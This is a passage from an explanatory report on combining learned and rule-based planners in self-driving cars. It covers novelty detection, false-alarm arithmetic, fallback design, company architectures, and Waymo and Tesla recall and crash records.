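It then chooses the candidate with the highest total. The constant $N_{\text{prior}}$ sets how much evidence it takes to overrule the rules.

Suppose $N_{\text{prior}}$ is 100 and the rules give candidate A a probability of 0.8 and candidate B 0.2. In a familiar scene, the network might assign 300 units of evidence to A and 700 to B. The totals are 380 and 720, so the vehicle follows B. In an unfamiliar scene with the same proportions but only 50 units of evidence, the totals are 95 and 55, so the vehicle follows A.

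Patrikar and colleagues trained the system in one city and tested its three-second plans in another. The rates below are percentages of plans.

| Training and test city | Planner | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Learned | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| | Rule-based | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Singapore to Boston | Learned | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| | Rule-based | 1.12 | 0.03 |
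| | RuleFuser | 0.90 | 0.03 |

In Singapore, RuleFuser was much safer than the learned planner but practically no safer than the rules alone. Its plans there were closer to human driving than those of the rules, with an average error of 0.96 metres instead of 1.08. In Boston, it had fewer collisions than either the learned planner or the rules. A simpler mixture that gave the rules a fixed weight in every scene did worse, which suggests that adjusting the weight to the scene is useful.

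The test was open-loop, so the recorded cars did not react to the planner. The rule-based planner assumed that the car behind would keep its speed, and it sometimes moved forward too slowly to avoid being rear-ended. Its collision rate may therefore include crashes that a real driver would have avoided by braking.

RuleFuser also depends on a network to recognise unfamiliar scenes. The estimated evidence fell by about two thirds when the system moved from Boston to Singapore, but by only a fifth when it moved from Singapore to Boston. Patrikar and colleagues point out that a small fall is not necessarily an error, because many scenes in a new city, such as following a straight lane, are already familiar. But if the network's estimate is too high in an unfamiliar scene, the learned planner can override the rules.

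### Detecting unfamiliar input

One way to recognise an unfamiliar scene is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, by Filos and colleagues, uses models that estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a plan $y$ in a scene $x$. The uncertainty of the plan is

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big],$$

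where $q_k$ is the estimate of model $k$. If three models give log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the variance is less than 0.01. If they give −2, −4 and −9, it is 8.7. The models learned from similar examples, so they tend to agree on familiar scenes. Outside those examples, nothing in the training forces them to agree.

The planner can also use the disagreement among the models to choose a safer plan. A cautious version scores each plan by the lowest rating any model gives it, then picks the plan with the highest score, so one overconfident model cannot cause the planner to choose a dangerous manoeuvre. Another version scores each plan by its average rating.

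Filos and colleagues tested this on CARNOVEL, a set of simulated routes with features that the training town lacked. The table gives the percentage of routes that each planner completed without a violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Average of several models | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Most pessimistic model | 87 | 88 | 42 |

Using several models helped everywhere, but even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout routes. A different imitation planner completed none of them even though it received the simulator's exact state, so better perception would not have been enough.

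Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. Disagreement was a useful signal, but the likelihood from a single model was not. They then let the system request demonstrations from the simulator's autopilot when its uncertainty passed a threshold. Success rates rose as the system learned from these demonstrations, but learning this way can also make a model forget what it learned earlier.

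A second approach measures how close a scene is to the training data. A driving network converts each scene into a list of numbers, its features, and similar scenes usually have similar features. Engineers can estimate how densely the training scenes fill each part of this feature space and raise an alarm when a new scene falls in a sparse part. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT*, presented in 2025, do this by learning a smooth flow that connects the training features with a simple distribution whose density they can calculate. For a scene with features $z_1$, the log-density is

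$$\log p(z_1) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot u_t(z_t)\,dt.$$

Here $z_0$ is the matching point in the simple distribution and $u_t$ is the velocity of the flow. The integral accounts for how much the flow spreads points out or squeezes them together.

A planner can still produce a bad plan in a familiar scene, for example during a left turn through dense traffic, so REDOUBT also checks the plan itself. A second network estimates the risk that the planned trajectory will cause a collision or leave the road, and REDOUBT combines this estimate with the planner's confidence in its proposals. It treats a decision as safe only if the scene is familiar and the risk is low.

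Wang and colleagues tested REDOUBT with four learned planners on nuPlan. They treated the most common half of the scenario types, which covers 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as novel. The full system flagged 90.5% of the cases they considered potentially unsafe, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two simpler methods. This recall does not show how often REDOUBT also flagged safe cases, since a detector that flags every case has a recall of 100%.

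In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, Wang and colleagues set the scene detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar scenes as novel. At that setting, it caught only 39% of novel scenes, though the best earlier method caught about 26%. Catching 90% would probably mean many more false alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a far better detector would produce mostly false alarms if novel situations are rare. Suppose 1 moment in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 99% of novel moments while raising a false alarm in 1% of familiar ones. Out of a million moments, 100 are novel and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms in 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar moments. The probability that an alarm is correct is

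$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

If the detector runs once a second, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average but meets a novel moment only about once every 2.8 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. REDOUBT's scene detector had a measured detection rate of 39% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct.

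Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% only if false alarms in successive moments were independent. About half the remaining alarms would then be correct. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so a harmless oddity, such as a strange advertisement on a van, can trigger the detector for as long as it stays in view.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. Slowing down slightly every few minutes is a nuisance, but emergency braking can cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 30 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s when a false alarm makes the ego vehicle brake at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², that car hits the ego vehicle at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead, both cars stop without colliding.

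This favours a gradual response, such as RuleFuser's, over a switch that stops the vehicle whenever a scene looks unfamiliar. Checking a plan's consequences can also work better in unfamiliar scenes, because the vehicle doesn't need to respond to the strange van if the planned trajectory stays well clear of it.

### What a check cannot do

A check that shares the planner's perception cannot protect a person whom perception has missed, however good its rules are. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 encounters the planner chooses a dangerous trajectory around someone it has detected, and the check corrects 95% of these. Suppose also that perception misses someone in the vehicle's path in 1 of every 5,000 encounters. Dangerous plans then get through in

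$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000} + \frac{1}{5{,}000} = \frac{1}{4{,}000}$$

of encounters. Even a check that corrected every detected error would reduce this only to 1 in 5,000.

Wrong forecasts have a similar effect. For example, some cars in HUGSIM steer straight at the ego vehicle. Mosaic's check assumes that other cars keep a constant speed and direction, so it could not anticipate such a turn before it began.

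A check can also act too late. Vitelli and colleagues describe a simulated case in which the learned planner drove close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic, and the check accepted this because the trajectory did not collide with anything. When an oncoming car then suddenly changed speed, the fallback could no longer leave a comfortable distance between the two vehicles.

The length of time that the check looks ahead matters for the same reason. If a check warns of a stationary obstacle 2 seconds before impact, a vehicle travelling at speed $v$ is $2v$ metres away and needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. It can stop in time only if

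$$v \le 4b,$$

with $v$ in metres per second and $b$ in metres per second squared. Braking at 8 m/s², it can stop from up to 32 m/s (115 km/h). If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the limit is 16 m/s (58 km/h), even with no delay in the brakes. Above that speed, the check would reject the learned plan only after a crash had become unavoidable by braking.

The usual fallback is to stop, which is dangerous in some places. A vehicle stopped on a motorway or just beyond a blind bend may be hit from behind, and stopping on a railway crossing is worse. SafetyNet's alternatives include keeping a steady speed or following the car ahead, so it doesn't have to stop after every rejected plan. Mosaic can only make an emergency stop once both its proposals fail. It stops in a straight line, so in a bend it could take the vehicle out of its lane.

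### Independent sensing and a verified way out

The best way to reduce missed objects is to give the safety check its own sensors and perception software. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, worked this way, and Mobileye's two perception systems follow the same principle. In the example above, if a second system independently detected 99 out of 100 people whom the first one missed, the two together would miss 1 person in 500,000 instead of 1 in 5,000.

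It is difficult to make a safety check independent of the planner in the situations that matter most. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the vehicle, and two networks trained on similar data may both fail to recognise an unusual object. Radar and laser scanners help because they can detect an object without classifying it. But if the vehicle brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it also brakes for the false detections of both.

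Online verification addresses the problem of acting too late, because the vehicle carries out a stretch of the learned plan only if the software has verified a fail-safe trajectory from the end of that stretch. In SafetyNet's failure case, the software would have rejected the position near the line unless the vehicle could still respond safely to any change in the oncoming car's speed that it assumed possible. On the wet road, where stopping from 20 m/s takes 5 seconds, it would have had to look ahead for the full stopping time instead of a fixed 2 seconds.

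A check that allows for everything other road users could do would reject more plans and make the vehicle drive more cautiously. Even with SafetyNet's simpler check, the vehicle fell well behind the human driver 29.5% more often. SafetyNet, PILOT, RuleFuser and Mosaic all rely on forecasts of what other road users will do, so their test results do not show how much progress a learned planner would lose under the stricter check.

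Verification can also help where stopping is dangerous. A fail-safe trajectory can instead lead to the shoulder, as in the highway simulation by Pek and colleagues, or to a safe distance behind another car. Engineers still have to specify where the vehicle can safely stop. For example, with a rule against stopping on a railway crossing, the software would let the vehicle enter only if it had verified a way to clear the tracks.

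## What do companies build, and what have their fleets shown?

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, says it combines a learned planner with a separate safety check. Its driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles. NVIDIA and Mobileye describe their own combinations, while Tesla and Wayve argue for a single model trained to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Most public information about these designs comes from the companies, which all have products to sell. Other evidence comes from crash rates, recalls and federal investigations involving their fleets.

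### Waymo's model and its validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large driving model with three parts. One network quickly combines data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects and learned features that describe the scene in more detail. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire, this model can signal that Waymo's car should turn around or take another route, even if the lanes around the fire are clear. A third network uses the outputs of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

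The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. The company also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where another model, called the Critic, evaluates the driving. Training corrects all three networks based on errors in the output, so the system is end-to-end in the broad sense. But it also produces an explicit list of objects and lanes, which a separate check can test a trajectory against.

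Waymo had earlier built EMMA, a research model that turns camera images directly into trajectories. According to Understanding AI, EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, given its head start.

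Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the check as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every proposed trajectory. The system compares each one with "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", using techniques such as reinforcement learning. It is unclear from this description how strict the limits are in practice. The software might calculate directly whether a trajectory crosses a red light, or a network might make an estimate that could be wrong.

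Waymo calls the layer independent but also says that the driving model supplies signals for validating trajectories, so the layer and the model may share some errors. Neither account explains whether the layer has its own perception, which laws it covers, what the vehicle does after the layer rejects a trajectory, or how often that happens.

### NVIDIA's checks and Mobileye's argument from data

NVIDIA supplies driving software to carmakers. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo, the company's reasoning model for driving, with "independent safety checks" but does not explain how they work. NVIDIA describes DRIVE AV, its software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, as a combination of classical perception and end-to-end models. "Classical" refers to perception here, so the description does not establish that an explicit planner checks the learned one. A human driver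 must supervise DRIVE AV in the CLA.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with overlapping sensors and a map built from data that other vehicles collect. Mobileye adds its safe-distance rules, RSS, as principles that "don't need to be learned".

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, defend this design with an argument from statistics. They divide a learned system's error into two parts:

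$$\text{total error} = \text{bias} + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is error that comes from a system's inability to represent everything that matters. Variance is error that comes from fitting the training data too closely, which makes a model fail on new examples. A system designed to reduce the street to a list of objects may lose useful information, which adds bias, but it needs much less data to learn how to drive, which lowers variance. An end-to-end model keeps more information and relies on huge amounts of data to reduce variance.

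Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate how much data this takes with an example in which a model cannot handle 1,000 rare situations, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving. Together, these situations cause one failure per million hours. Developers would have to fix 900 of them to reach one failure per 10 million hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would encounter about one such situation a day, and the two researchers estimate that fixing the 900 would take around three years.

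Their estimate is too low, because the remaining situations turn up less often as developers fix the others. With $k$ situations left, the fleet waits $1{,}000/k$ days on average for the next one, so the expected total is

$$\sum_{k=101}^{1000} \frac{1{,}000}{k} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ days},$$

or a little over six years. This makes their case stronger, but the example also assumes that each fix helps with only one situation. A model that learns to avoid an overturned lorry might also avoid an overturned bus. On the other hand, retraining can make a model worse at something else, which the example ignores. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how rare situations are really distributed. Engineers who write rules face the same difficulty, since they also discover missing rules one at a time.

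Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that an end-to-end model can use its data better if it also learns to identify every object in its camera images. A tractor is rarely directly in front of a car but often appears somewhere in an image, so a model trained to label everything has many more examples of tractors. They also argue that an end-to-end system still depends on human decisions, because developers choose its data. Tesla, for instance, had to remove recordings of drivers who rolled through stop signs.

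### One model for the whole task

Elluswamy defends Tesla's single model partly on the grounds that human values are hard to write down. When the British company Wayve started in 2017, it rejected the usual method of splitting driving into parts and programming most of them by hand. According to Understanding AI, Wayve argues that one network trained on the whole task adapts more easily to unfamiliar cities and conditions. Both companies also appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", a view in AI research that simple methods with more data and computing power eventually beat designs that rely on human expertise.

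This does not clearly favour a single undivided model, because Waymo's model can also learn from broad data and, according to Understanding AI, seems able to handle new cities too.

Wayve's design seems less uniform than the company suggests. A company diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Wayve has not explained how it works. In 2024, Wayve described an emergency reflex, trained in simulation, that could use additional sensors. The reflex could be part of the main network or closer to a separate check. The difference would matter a great deal if the main network failed.

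### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a software fault in 3,067 vehicles. The company explained the fault in a recall filing required by NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A vehicle that calculated it was in a bus's way could move on. This feature did not cause the problem until August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. After the update, vehicles that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove off.

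Police or school authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. No collisions occurred. By 17 November, Waymo had updated every affected vehicle so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the fleet drives about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, 12 citations in just over seven weeks amount to one per 1.2 million miles. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a more useful rate, because most miles do not include one. The consequences could also have been severe. In one case, according to the school district in Austin, Texas, a vehicle passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

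The violations continued after the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo received 20 citations in Austin between the start of the school year and 1 December, the last of them after the company said it had fixed the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

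A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which reports preliminary findings, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus loading students in Austin. The vehicle then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

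In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Flooded roads and a power cut

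On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to The Washington Times (2026), this happened in San Antonio, and the flood swept the vehicle away without injuring anyone.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, as it states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It left the report's field for the cause blank. As an interim measure, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how a vehicle would respond if it still met floodwater. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, according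 to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo vehicles stalled in the streets. CBS News mentions the stoppage but gives no cause. Dark traffic lights could have confused the vehicles' perception, or a cautious rule could have required each vehicle to stop until a remote assistant confirmed that it could proceed. If many vehicles requested help at once, they could wait a long time even though each had followed its rule correctly. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one vehicle, but a stalled fleet can block streets that emergency services need.

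### Construction zones on freeways

In April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes the May events to the vehicles prioritising freeway hazards incorrectly "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

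Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the vehicle might be in one. The company had resumed freeway driving by the end of the month. On 5 November, three of its vehicles entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

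California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states. It said the encounters in the construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions.

Both rule-based and learned planners had also shown weaknesses in simulated work zones. The repeated incursions show that a company can still have trouble with work zones despite having a separate check on each trajectory and far more data than the researchers who ran those simulations. It is unclear from the incursions whether the learned model or the check was mainly at fault.

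### How one failure can have several causes

The table gives possible explanations for the school-bus and flood cases. Waymo has confirmed only some of the explanations for the school-bus cases. For the flood, it has confirmed only that the vehicle detected potentially dangerous water.

| Possible cause | School bus | Flooded road |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The system cannot tell whether the bus's signals are active | It detects water but underestimates the depth |
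| Prediction | It expects the bus to move off | It expects a car behind to hit the vehicle if it stops |
| Priorities | Clearing the way outranks waiting | Avoiding a stop on a fast road outranks avoiding water |
| Training | The model has too few examples of stopped buses | It copies drivers who slow down for shallow puddles |
| Safety check | The check omits the law or has the wrong information | It looks for collisions but has no limit on water |
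| Operations | A remote assistant gives the wrong answer | The company allows driving where floods are likely |

The first school-bus violations can support arguments for either explicit constraints or learned models. A hard constraint against passing a school bus with flashing lights would have kept the vehicle stopped, whatever it predicted about the bus. But the vehicle drove off because of a feature that engineers had added to keep it out of the way of buses, and a model trained on careful drivers might not have learned to drive off. Waymo does not say whether the feature was a written rule, a penalty or part of a learned model.

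Waymo says that its validation layer checks traffic laws, but the layer did not prevent these violations. It may not have covered this law in autumn 2025, or it may have relied on the same mistaken prediction. Waymo published its fullest description of the layer nearly a year later, and the layer could have changed in between.

The January violation needs a different explanation, and it may need a different repair from violations that look the same to a bystander. If the software accepted the assistant's answer as correct, a hard constraint would no longer have applied, so it would not have prevented the violation. Waymo could make the vehicle wait whenever its cameras and the assistant disagree, but a wrong detection might then leave the vehicle stuck behind an ordinary bus.

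The flood case is even less clear. An explicit rule to stop before deep water would have prevented it if the vehicle could estimate the depth, but a camera or laser scanner mostly detects the surface. Speed also makes the decision harder, because a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph (18 m/s), compared with 16 metres from 25 mph. If perception recognises deep water too late, the vehicle can slow down and still end up in it, as it would if the planner had wrongly chosen to continue.

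Waymo could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning each event in simulation and correcting one element at a time. If the vehicle stayed put when given a correct prediction of what the bus would do, that would suggest the original prediction was at fault, whereas if it still drove off, the fault would lie in the priorities or the check. The recall filings contain no such results.

### Waymo's crash rates

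Waymo's crash statistics are much more favourable than its recall record. In December 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. By November 2026, it claimed reductions of 95% in serious crashes and 82% in all crashes that caused injury. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers.

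Such a comparison divides one crash rate by another:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{C_W / M_W}{C_H / M_H}.$$

Here $C_W$ is the number of Waymo's crashes and $M_W$ its mileage, while $C_H$ and $M_H$ are the corresponding human figures. The human rate is harder to establish. It should cover similar streets and crashes of the same severity. Drivers often fail to report minor crashes, so police records can make human driving look safer than it is. Records of serious crashes are more complete, but such crashes are rare, so the estimate is less precise.

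Suppose an automated fleet had 4 serious crashes over a mileage in which human drivers would have had 40. The reduction is 90%. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying reduction would run from about 74% to 97%, without counting uncertainty about the human rate. But crashes caused by a shared software fault may not be independent. All the affected Waymo vehicles received the prediction change that led to the school-bus violations, and seven vehicles entered construction zones on one day in May. When failures cluster like this, the uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates.

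Waymo gives no such interval for its public claim of a "more than ten-fold" reduction in serious-injury crashes. Moderate errors in the estimated human crash rate would not eliminate a reduction that large. For instance, if the correct human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, a claimed 95% reduction would become 90%.

Raw crash counts are less useful than rates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. But Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service, and the count doesn't account for mileage or fault. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell. For example, if crashes triple while mileage quadruples,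 the rate drops by a quarter.

Even an accurate crash rate says little about unfamiliar situations, because ordinary driving dominates it. Imagine that one mile in 10,000 is unfamiliar and that human drivers face the same risk on every mile. A vehicle that is ten times safer than humans on ordinary miles but ten times more dangerous on unfamiliar ones would have

$$0.9999 \times 0.1 + 0.0001 \times 10 = 0.101$$

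times the human crash rate. The overall reduction would still be about 90%. The low crash rate and the trouble with school buses, floods and construction zones are therefore compatible. None of the reported school-bus or freeway violations needed to end in a crash to reveal a fault.

### Tesla's driverless service and driver assistance

Tesla's driverless service began carrying passengers in Texas in 2025 and later expanded to Florida. According to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Hours After Austin Launch*, some of its modified Model Y cars still had human backup drivers in September 2026. Tesla then added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that 45 Cybercabs were registered in Texas at the launch, while Waymo had more than 1,000 vehicles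 in Los Angeles alone.

NHTSA opened an audit on the Cybercab's first day of service to examine whether Tesla had correctly certified a vehicle without conventional controls. A later complaint is more relevant to planning. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the record lists no crashes. The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition when it opened the file in October. Neither proceeding provides a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

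Tesla's much larger fleet of privately owned cars uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road and intervene. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 2,882,566 of these cars over traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites cars that drove through red lights. Reuters (2025) reported that the agency was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and that some cars had entered lanes against the direction of traffic.

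A separate investigation concerns fog, sun glare and airborne dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and listed nine crashes by the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that more than 3.2 million cars are affected and that the agency found cases in which the system warned drivers too late, lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

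Tesla's system relies only on cameras, so these visibility failures may come more from the sensors than from the planner. They also involve the warnings to drivers. Red-light violations have more possible causes. The system may have missed the signal, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly and chosen the wrong action. In each case, the driver also failed to intervene in time.

Tesla publishes favourable statistics on the safety of its vehicles. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Edward Markey cited a Reuters investigation that, he wrote, found the analysis behind these statistics weak and misleading (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He also criticised gaps in the agency's data on automated vehicles.

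### Why the fleets do not settle the argument about planners

Waymo's vehicles use cameras, radar, laser scanners and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. If Waymo has fewer crashes, the reason could be better sensing rather than a better planner. The two companies also drive in different places, which affects their crash rates. Suppose two fleets use the same planner, which has one injury crash per million miles on city streets and 0.25 on freeways. A fleet that drives only in the city would have a rate of 1, while one that drives half its miles on freeways would have a rate of 0.625, more than a third lower.

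Human supervision can distort the comparison even more. If a learned planner made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver corrected 99% of these errors, the car would crash about once in a million miles. A driverless car whose planner made such an error every 500,000 miles would crash twice as often, even though its planner was 50 times more reliable. Waymo's record also reflects some human involvement, because its remote assistants answer questions from the vehicles and can make mistakes, as one did in Austin.

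Comparing one fleet before and after a software update avoids many of these differences. Waymo's August 2025 release changed the software but not the sensors or most of the streets, and the company's engineers then noticed more vehicles passing school buses. This is better evidence about a particular part of the software than any comparison between Waymo and Tesla, but the release contained other changes, and the return to school may have increased encounters with buses. A stronger test would be to run the old and new software on the same recorded encounters, with and without the validation layer, and publish how often each version passed a stopped bus.
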